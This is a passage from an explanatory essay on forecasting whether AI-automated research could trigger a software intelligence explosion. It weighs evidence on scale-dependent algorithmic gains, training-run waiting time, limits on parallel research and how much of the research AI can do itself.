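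The symmetry doesn't hold when σ is below 1. In the example with a share of 72%, cutting research labour tenfold slows research by a factor of about 2.4, and cutting it a hundredfold slows research by a factor of 10, while no increase in labour can speed it up more than 2.3 times. So a low ceiling is compatible with Greenblatt's guess about the slow company if the company's handicap is equivalent to losing about 99% of its research labour. But the returns to better thinking would still have to run out, by coincidence, just above the level of the people who work at AI companies now. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiment version, though he doesn't think it is fatal.

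## Checking whether small experiments predict large training runs

Davidson's case for a high ceiling assumes that researchers short of chips could learn much of what they need from small training runs. They could if a method that saves compute in a small run saves the same proportion in a large one. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the new method needs. One small trial is enough to measure the gain if it is the same at every size. If it changes with size, researchers have to find out how, which may take larger runs than their chips allow.

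### Why the winner can change with size

Filtering the training text can help a small run but hurt a large one. A small run uses only a fraction of the available text, so choosing the best of it helps. A large run needs far more text, and strict filtering probably leaves too little. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which filtering helped when compute was scarce, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

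A large gain may also not show up in small runs. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues studied how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more text. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, a recipe now called Chinchilla. Later studies traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much extra compute Kaplan's recipe needs if Chinchilla is right. By its formula, the recipes are almost equally good in a run of 10^19 arithmetic operations, so a team that compared them only at that size would have seen little reason to switch. At 1.3 × 10^22, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, Kaplan's recipe needs 3.7 times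 as much compute, and by 10^24 it needs more than ten times as much.

To guard against this, researchers train both methods at several model sizes. They have to retune each method at every size, because a setting that suits a small model can ruin a larger one. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, or 88 short runs per design, before their main comparison. Researchers then plot loss against compute on logarithmic scales and fit a line to each method's best runs. If the lines are parallel, the gain will probably hold at larger sizes, but if they spread apart or converge, the gain depends on size.

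If each rung of the ladder uses three times the compute of the one below, the top rung takes about two thirds of the total. Testing every idea on the bottom rungs and promoting only the winners would save compute, but it would discard any method that helps only near the top. Even clever analysis of the bottom rungs might not identify such a method.

### What the ladder showed for language models

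Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They started with ablations, replacing one part of a modern transformer with an older version and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Their model had only 3.6 million parameters.

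| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Updating the model with the AdamW rule instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67× |
| A newer way of marking word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer formula inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed everything in the table except the update rule, along with a small change to the type of rescaling, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but they measured 1.33-fold from the fitted lines, or 2.7-fold from individual training runs. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Forecasters should be wary of multiplying many small gains from automated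 researchers' separate trials.

They mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. At small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for three improvements they didn't test, including better data, raise the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

On the ladder, however, the lines for the LSTM and the transformer spread apart. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted lines imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The lines for the early and modern transformers were almost parallel, so the many refinements since 2017 seem to help about equally at every size.

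Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 2023 levels of compute. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer gives a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla another 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains grow with size, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The total is about 2.1-fold a year, while the 76-fold gain at small scale is about 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the rates as 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples each year, their rates give an r of 0.83 at frontier scale and 0.37 at small scale, by the same division of growth rates as before.

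### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments measured the lines spreading apart, but the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation from those measurements. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho objects that the experiments stop at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions reach as far as 10^23. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% can move the 3,360-fold total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the lines are held fixed at a size the experiments covered. Gundlach and colleagues put the total for the same years at 6,930 in an earlier abstract.

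We can partly check the extrapolation at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. The extended lines give the transformer a 77-fold advantage there. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the advantage at between 20-fold and 50-fold, using figures from the original transformer paper, where the best older translation model took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train and the basic transformer took 3.3 × 10^18. The extrapolation is therefore roughly right but may be too steep. LSTMs could also do better than the experiments suggest, because few people have tuned them for large runs.

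Other omissions may bias the result in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with size, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates disagree badly, but both suggest that more of the past progress depended on scale. Nobody has a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought suspects that it also works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from being rewarded for success.

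The choice of baseline matters as much as the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in how much compute they use. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, assuming the constant twofold gain. Forecasting progress on fixed hardware requires the gain over today's best method at today's size, which a record measured against a 2012 design can greatly overstate.

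Forethought tried to remove the effect of scale, using an earlier version of the same paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. Had every run stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the arrival of the transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

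### What past inventions cost to develop

The record of individual inventions gives more support to the comparison with software. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. They are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could confirm that they worked without training a model, though some tests briefly needed many chips. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations took less compute than training GPT-2.

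Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute per innovation has risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year (the 95% interval is 1.9 to 3.4). Cheaper chips explain only part of the rise, since compute per dollar improved by about 1.3-fold a year. Either good ideas increasingly need bigger trials, or researchers ran bigger trials because they had the chips. Barnett found that papers whose authors had more hardware also used more compute, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

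If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, still 10 to 100 times less than a frontier training run in 2025. A company could then give up one 2025-scale frontier run and use the compute to run the published experiments behind 10 to 100 innovations. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models, which means the typical experiment has shrunk about 1.6-fold a year relative to training runs. Progress has not obviously halted as a result.

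However, Barnett counted only what the successful papers reported, leaving out failed attempts. Only some of those papers tested their ideas at large scale, and companies do much of that testing later and in private. His figures therefore show that useful ideas often start in small experiments, but not how much compute it took before a company trusted one enough to use it in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

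### A model in which better algorithms stop helping

Estimates that credit algorithms with whatever compute doesn't explain assume that capability (C) equals A × T, where T is training compute, so that A is C ÷ T. On that assumption, doubling A is always as good as doubling the chips. In the extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, A stops helping once it exceeds T:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. The table uses invented numbers.

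| Training compute (T) | Efficiency (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 90,000 |

In the first two rows, better algorithms raise capability fivefold. In the third, the algorithms are ten times better than those in the second, but capability does not rise because the training run is too small to use them. In the last row, compute triples and capability rises ninefold.

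With T fixed, capability can never exceed T². A company starting from the first row has a fivefold gain left, which would take less than two years at 2.5-fold a year, and less if AI did the research. After that, a 1% rise in A raises capability by 0%. This makes one term of the three-term condition for self-sustaining acceleration zero, so the condition fails whatever the value of r and however much research labour is available.

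The model also shows how the historical record could mislead. Once A is larger than T, capability is T², so efficiency measured as C ÷ T equals T. If compute grows fourfold a year, measured efficiency does too, even if nobody invents anything.

Real algorithms are not this extreme. The transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny runs, though by less than in large ones. It is harder to say how quickly the benefit of better algorithms would fall on fixed hardware. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude, which suggests that capability responds steadily to compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that we can infer the same for algorithms only if A and T enter as a simple product, and the spreading lines are evidence that they don't.

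### Would companies have found other methods?

The evidence also fits Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that companies found large-run methods because their runs kept growing. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has more reason to look for methods that work well at that size than to perfect methods for its current runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest we don't already have a design for superintelligence that we merely lack the chips to train, partly because people without enough chips would not look for one and could not test it. Fixed compute would encourage work on getting more out of small runs, and academic laboratories already do some of it.

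Some evidence points to progress without more compute. Ho's essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Ho also reports that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. This counts against the capped model as a literal description. It is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because small models can learn from the answers of larger ones, and a company with no new chips would not have ever-larger models for its small models to learn from.

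Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If companies found large-run methods because there are few others to find, a forecaster should start from the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year or less and expect further improvements to add less and less to capability. AI researchers would speed up the search, but its gains would probably still dwindle. If companies found those methods because they were looking for them, the 1.5-fold rate is closer to a lower bound, since few well-funded teams were trying to improve small runs. The historical r is then a poor guide to a search redirected toward small runs, which might go very well or might have fewer methods to find.

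Forethought suggests that some methods become worthwhile only above a certain amount of compute, which could raise either forecast. Researchers explore each new pool of methods gradually once they have enough compute, so the newest pool is always the least explored. A company whose hardware stopped growing at 10^27 operations per run would therefore have a pool that hardly anyone had searched, unlike a company stuck at 10^18. Automated researchers might get through that pool quickly, which would look like an explosion until they exhausted it. The record of smaller runs doesn't show how large the pool is.

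## Counting the time that training runs and experiments take

Even a company with plenty of compute for experiments has to wait for them to finish, which is a separate limit on its research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and ten trials to run, each of which takes ten days on 10,000 chips. If the trials are independent, the company can run them all at once and finish in ten days. If each trial depends on the result of the one before, they take 100 days, although they use the same amount of compute. Running each trial on all the chips would cut the total back to ten days only if trials ran ten times faster on ten times as many chips, and many don't speed up that much.

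### The waits in one generation

Developers wait at five points between one model and its successor.

| Wait | How long it lasts | What more machines can do | What they can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | Minutes to days | Run many different trials at once | A chain of trials in which each depends on the last |
| Ablations | As long as a trial of the same size | Run nearly all of them at once | The later test of whether the surviving changes work together |
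| Main pretraining run | Three months or more | Make each training step faster, up to a point | The order of the steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Rarely disclosed | Collect many attempts at a task at once | The time one attempt takes, and the order of the updates |
| Evaluation | Rarely disclosed | Run many tests at once | The longest single test, and human judgement of the results |

The second row matters because Gundlach and colleagues found that gains from separate ablations don't simply multiply. A team that tests fifty changes at once still needs at least one more round to find out which work together.

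Only pretraining times are well documented publicly. According to Epoch AI, the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Outsiders mostly have to guess how long other training runs and experiments take. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back automated research. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report how long their improvement cycles take, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic scoring.

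### Why more chips don't remove the wait

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in a long series of small steps, a procedure called gradient descent. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate how to change each number so that the model predicts that text better, and update all the numbers. The next batch has to go through the updated model, so a step can't begin until the one before it has finished. The basic version of the original transformer took 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each, or roughly 12 hours on eight chips.

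Extra chips can shorten such a run in two ways. They can share the work of each step, but then they have to exchange results during the step, which takes up more of the time as the number of chips grows. They can also process bigger batches, which give a more accurate direction for each change to the model, so it needs fewer steps. Once the direction is accurate enough, bigger batches barely reduce the number of steps.

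Companies have not exhausted these methods. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips for around two months. That is 2,000 times as many chips as the basic transformer used, but only about 120 times as long. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

With fixed hardware, the extra chips for a training run would have to come from experiments. If the final run takes about 10% of a year's research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, using all the research chips could finish it in about five weeks. This assumes the work can be divided perfectly among the chips, and it would require stopping every experiment during that time.

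Reinforcement learning adds another wait, because the model has to finish an attempt at a task before anyone can score it. If each attempt takes two hours and training needs 500 rounds of attempts and updates, the rounds take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, no matter how many attempts run in parallel. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself. This wait probably gets longer as developers train models on longer tasks.

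### Speeding up only half of the cycle

Suppose a generation takes 3 months of research followed by 3 months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, and progress is 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast research would shrink the cycle to 3 months, which only doubles the pace.

The result depends heavily on how long research takes at the start. Leading models appear roughly one to two years apart, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), while training takes about three months. The table holds training time at three months and varies the initial research time.

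| Research before training | Speed-up if research is 10 times faster | Speed-up if research is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 months | 3.1 | 4 |
| 15 months | 4.0 | 6 |

The example also leaves out the research that happens while a model trains. If all the research for the next model happens during the current three-month run, a new model already arrives every three months, and faster research can't shorten that cycle. But it can improve each model more, because at ten times the speed, researchers do as much in three months as they used to do in two and a half years.

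Computer scientists have known both calculations for decades. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that must run in sequence limits how much faster the whole job can go. Gustafson's law is based on the observation that people with faster machines usually take on a bigger job instead of finishing the old one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, compares the two. A forecaster can use Amdahl's law to estimate how soon the next model will arrive and Gustafson's to estimate how much better it could be.

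Bigger jobs don't fully make up for the wait, because the AI researchers who do two and a half years' worth of work in three months are copies of the old model throughout. Their discoveries improve only the next generation of researchers, which isn't available until the training run ends.

### Buying shorter runs with efficiency

A company can also shorten the run. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for a given capability, the company can train a more capable model in the usual three months, or an equally capable one in six weeks. Cutting the run from three months to one gives up a threefold gain in that generation, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace of about 2.5-fold a year. This loss happens only once, because later gains can go into capability again. The chips that finish early can also do other work.

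How short should a run be? Suppose that a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, and that a run can use only the methods known when it starts. Starting later gives the run better methods but less time. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g and the run lasts d years, then

value of the run ∝ d × e^(−g × d)

which is highest when d = 1/g. At 2.5-fold a year, g is 0.92 and the best length is about 13 months, somewhat longer than Epoch AI's limit. If research went ten times faster, the best length would fall to about 40 days.

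A company has a reason to shorten its runs as research speeds up, even if nobody there is thinking about feedback loops. The 40-day run uses a tenth as much compute as the 13-month one, but at the new pace better algorithms make up the difference in about three months. The calculation no longer holds when the best length is shorter than the time needed to do the training steps in sequence.

### Does retraining block an explosion?

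In the median case of Tom Davidson's Forethought note, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which means that λ − β is 0.2 in the Jones equation. If models also have to be retrained, the overall pace doubles only when research and training both take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research time, and the company uses a sixth to halve the length of the training run. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer, but it still happens.

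Retraining lowers the most explosive forecasts the most and hardly changes the moderate ones. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two. In the slower example used earlier, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the requirement rises from ten doublings to eleven.

Davidson then built a spreadsheet model that begins on the day AI takes over all the research. Software is already doubling every month or so by then, about ten times faster than in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

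| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. This result differs so much from the 20% because the two calculations make different assumptions about the period before the model starts. The first assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as research got faster. The spreadsheet assumes that runs still take 30 or 100 days when automation arrives, so the wait for the first run is long compared with everything that follows.

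Which is more realistic depends on whether automation comes gradually or suddenly. With software doubling every month, the formula above gives a best run length of about 44 days, so the 30-day column is probably closer to what a sensible company would do than the 100-day column. But if a sudden jump to full automation causes the large slowdown, a forecaster who expects such a jump should also expect the larger delay.

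The spreadsheet measures waiting time only roughly. With retraining, half of the compute goes to training and half to research, whereas without retraining all of it goes to research, so some of the delay comes from having less research compute. The model also adds new training to the existing system continuously, but a company that started from scratch would get nothing from its new algorithms until a whole run had finished. Davidson also assumes that a run that uses half the compute takes half the time, and he says that retraining could slow things down much more if training doesn't parallelise that well.

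### Improving a model without retraining it

Some improvements don't require a long pretraining run. Developers can give an existing model better instructions, better tools or a better surrounding program, or train it further on new tasks. They can also make it more efficient, which lets them run more copies the same day. Forethought leaves these gains out of the retraining model and says that, if they are large, they could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without any new pretraining.

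Chan and colleagues list repeated improvement of one model as a possible way around the wait, but say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord is more doubtful, pointing out that feedback loops in AI vary enormously in length. Redesigning the program around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects the gains from each to run out quickly if the other parts stay the same. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions will probably improve for a while and then stop.

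Extra copies have a limit too, since each is no smarter than the original. Updates can improve models in the months between pretraining runs. Whether they can replace those runs depends on how much of a model's research ability comes from pretraining, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

### What a minimum cycle length does to growth

Growth can't reach infinity in finite time if the improvement cycle has a minimum length, but Ord shows that it can still outpace any exponential. Suppose that each cycle adds A² to A, where A is capability. This rule would produce infinite capability in finite time if improvement were continuous. In discrete steps starting from 2, A becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than 3 million.

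Ord thinks a milder path is plausible, in which each cycle raises A by a fixed proportion. Growth speeds up while automation shortens the cycle, then settles into a faster exponential once the cycle reaches its minimum length. If each cycle raises A by 50%, A grows 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle and about 130-fold with a one-month cycle. Much later, progress levels off as A nears an upper limit. A forecaster who saw only the first phase could easily mistake it for the start of an infinite explosion.

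A minimum training time also changes published forecasts. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if no other bottleneck appeared. By then efficiency would be doubling every two weeks, so it would rise about 100-fold during a three-month training run. Their equation assumes that each improvement helps the automated researchers immediately. If those researchers instead improve only once every three months, the tenfold rise takes a little over three years with the same parameters. Even this is an underestimate, because it assumes that a new model can use discoveries made up to the day it appears.

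*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in its equation. Its central quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It divides the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small gain produces a bigger one a cycle later and the effect grows, while below 1 the effect dies away.

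The reproduction number doesn't depend on the delay, so a long training run can't turn a self-amplifying process into a fading one. The delay does limit the speed, because the effect of an early gain can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle, however fast research goes.

For example, suppose the reproduction number is 1.2 and the level of research activity is such that an early gain would grow 1.22-fold a year without a delay. With a half-year delay, Burtsev's equation gives about 1.13-fold. Ten times the activity would raise growth to 7.4-fold a year without the delay, but only to about 1.36-fold with it. Even unlimited activity would give only 1.44-fold with the delay, because a year contains two cycles and each multiplies the gain by 1.2. Near the threshold, then, more research does little to speed up growth unless the cycle gets shorter.

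Strong enough feedback overcomes this. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, also with a half-year delay, AI goes from broad human-level competence to superintelligence in 0.45 years, which is less than one cycle. Gains made half a year earlier have already multiplied research productivity so much that the transition needs no further cycle. He chose the feedback strength and the half-year delay to illustrate the model, and no data support either. The scenario still shows that a delay of several months doesn't by itself rule out a transition that takes months.

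### Why λ can't stand in for waiting time

Both λ and serial time make extra researchers less useful, but λ cannot stand in for serial time because the two behave very differently when the number of researchers becomes huge. With any λ between 0 and 1, each doubling of research effort multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, so enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Serial time sets a maximum speed that adding researchers cannot raise.

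The difference is hard to see in records of modest growth. In the two-phase example, doubling research labour shortens the cycle from 6 months to 4.5, a 1.33-fold speed-up, if nobody duplicates any work. A forecaster who saw only this doubling would conclude that λ is about 0.415. The table shows what happens when the forecaster uses this λ to predict the speed-up from larger increases in labour.

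| Increase in research labour | Actual speed-up in the two-phase cycle | Speed-up predicted by λ = 0.415 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 18 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 310 |

The two models give identical results for the existing data, but their forecasts differ 150-fold. Companies have increased their staff by far less than the automated workforces that forecasters imagine, so the historical record mostly covers the top of the table, where the increases are small. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in order.

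The λ model can also fail because of the work of coordinating researchers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which the effort of communicating grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. If each new researcher added more communication work than research, the project would slow down, and no positive λ can represent that.

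The evidence on λ is poor. Erdil and colleagues' fit for chess gave 0.39, but Chan and colleagues got 1.40, with β at 1.01, when they averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research. A λ of 1.40 is above the Jones equation's maximum of 1 and, taken literally, means that AI researchers become more productive the more of them there are. More likely, the data can't separate λ from β, a common problem when effort and results rise together.

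This matters even if r is right, because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. The next table keeps r at 1.39, the ratio of the two averages, and keeps the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues assume for the first doubling of efficiency.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 3 years |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 4 years 8 months |

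None of these times includes waiting for training runs. A forecaster who accepts the value from chess gets a slow explosion, while Chan and colleagues get a fast one with the same r.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* to the assumption that enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

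Trammell also explains why research differs from ordinary production. A second identical robot factory doubles the number of robots produced, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first copy. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. Examples include a program that lets many AI agents work together on one project and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once.

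In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the research inputs and the amount of them that current parallelization technology can use. This puts a ceiling on research at any moment, which rises as the technology improves. Fixed experiment compute also creates a ceiling when σ is below 1, but the parallelization ceiling would remain even if chips were unlimited.

Trammell describes what happens after automation, when the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than steady growth requires, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough for steady growth, automation raises the growth rate only once.

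The Jones equation gives a rough version of these conditions. Let p be the percentage by which the ceiling rises when A rises by 1%, and suppose that AI researchers have already reached the ceiling. Research effort then grows as A^p instead of A, and progress accelerates only if

r × p > 1

If r is 1.4, progress can accelerate only if p is above about 0.71. If r is 1, p has to be above 1, in which case the ceiling would soon stop mattering. So an explosion on fixed hardware still requires r above 1, but that is no longer enough.

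Trammell's argument allows for a high ceiling on useful parallel work. He thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to combine their work. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records of experiments. Automation could therefore greatly increase the amount of useful parallel work. But this increase would happen only once, and a workforce that keeps doubling may reach even a much higher ceiling. Raising the ceiling further is itself a research problem, with its own limits on parallel work.

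Better coordination also doesn't remove the need to run training steps in order. Trammell says only advances such as faster chips will help with that, and a company with fixed hardware won't have them. It could still find algorithms that need fewer steps.

Some of the benefits of automation don't depend on the number of researchers, so the ceiling doesn't limit them directly. AI researchers could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, so fewer trials would have to run one after another. They could also become more varied in how they think than any human team. Trammell says they are much less varied today, because copies of one model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

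## Judging how much of the research AI can do by itself

Limits on compute and waiting time matter most once AI can do every research task that people do. Agents currently beat skilled people at some research tasks and fail at others, so a forecast also depends on which tasks they take over. Forecasters on both sides often overlook this. Those who compare AI research to software often assume that AI will do all the thinking, and those who compare it to laboratory science often accept that assumption and argue about chips instead.

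### When AI improves only part of the recipe

A growth spurt, or temporary burst of progress, stalls when AI can improve only some of the necessary parts of a training recipe. Cunningham and colleagues model a recipe with two parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here 1/A₁ and 1/A₂ are the amounts of compute that the two parts use. Suppose the recipe starts at 100 units of compute, AI can improve a part that uses 80, and the other part stays the same.

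| Gain in the part AI improves | Compute for that part | Compute for the other part | Gain in overall efficiency | Improved part's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 1 | 80% |
| 2-fold | 40 | 20 | 1.7 | 67% |
| 10-fold | 8 | 20 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 100-fold | 0.8 | 20 | 4.8 | 4% |

Improving only the first part can make the recipe at most five times as efficient, because the other part still needs 20 units.

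The falling share in the last column also weakens the feedback loop. A 1% efficiency gain in the improved part raises overall efficiency by 1% times that part's share of the compute, so the three-term product that must exceed 1 for self-sustaining acceleration is multiplied by the same share. If the product would be 1.5 with AI improving everything, it starts at 1.2 here and falls to 1 once the improved part has doubled in efficiency. After that, AI's progress on its own part slows. Efficiency growth for the whole recipe slows even sooner, because each further gain saves less compute.

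Some parts also have little room to improve. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, the best possible kernel is only twice as fast.

A stalled burst can restart if AI learns to improve the part holding the recipe back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architecture. If so, the most software-like parts of AI research would improve first. A forecaster who extrapolates from those early gains would be assuming that the whole recipe is as easy to improve as those parts.

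### Skills for AI research and skills for other work

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that make training more efficient, from broad capabilities, which matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. The researchers find it plausible that scaling up could be enough for models to overtake people at improving algorithms, because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Scaling up might not be enough for other practical work, where a shortage of data may hold models back.

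How fast the broad skills improve depends on how much each efficiency gain helps them. Suppose that a 1% rise in training efficiency (A) now makes AI 0.5% better at legal work, and that this figure falls to 0.25% while the growth rate of A doubles. Legal work then improves at the same pace as before. Narrow progress could still improve broad skills. For example, a system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

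Some research tasks may need broad skills, such as deciding which problem is worth a month of work or whether a surprising result is real. If so, AI would speed up the well-defined optimisations, but the self-improvement loop would still depend on people for the rest.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, work out what happens in that case. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly, while agents pick quickly but only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

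apples left = h × e^(−a×x − b×y) + (1 − h) × e^(−b×y)

where x is spending on agents, y is spending on people, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. Agents appear only in the term for the low apples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. One unit of spending is the amount people would need to find 63% of the apples on their own.

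| Spending | Apples left if people do all the picking | Apples left if agents do all the picking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but people catch up after about 0.9 units of spending, and the agents always leave at least 40% of the apples, however much the company spends on them. The cheapest plan is to spend the first 0.36 units on agents, which leaves half the apples, and everything after that on people. People alone would have needed 0.69 units to get that far. After the switch, each dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without agents, so the agents save the company some money once, and research then continues at its earlier pace.

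In models where AI adds to the research workforce, an improvement counts the same towards A whoever finds it. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, a recipe that agents have already worked over leaves the next agent very little to improve, even if it is only as efficient as a recipe that only people have improved. Running a second copy of the agent therefore doesn't double the gain, but a new generation of models with a longer reach brings another jump. In practice the jumps may blur into a smooth trend, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to refine.

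Cunningham and Shetty also let agents become more capable as they find improvements. The process sustains itself if enough improvements lie just beyond the agents' current abilities for each increase in ability to lead to a larger one. It is unknown whether there are enough. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments and the help that agents give people. Its estimates of what agents could add in March 2026 are also loose, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

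### Optimisation that a computer can check

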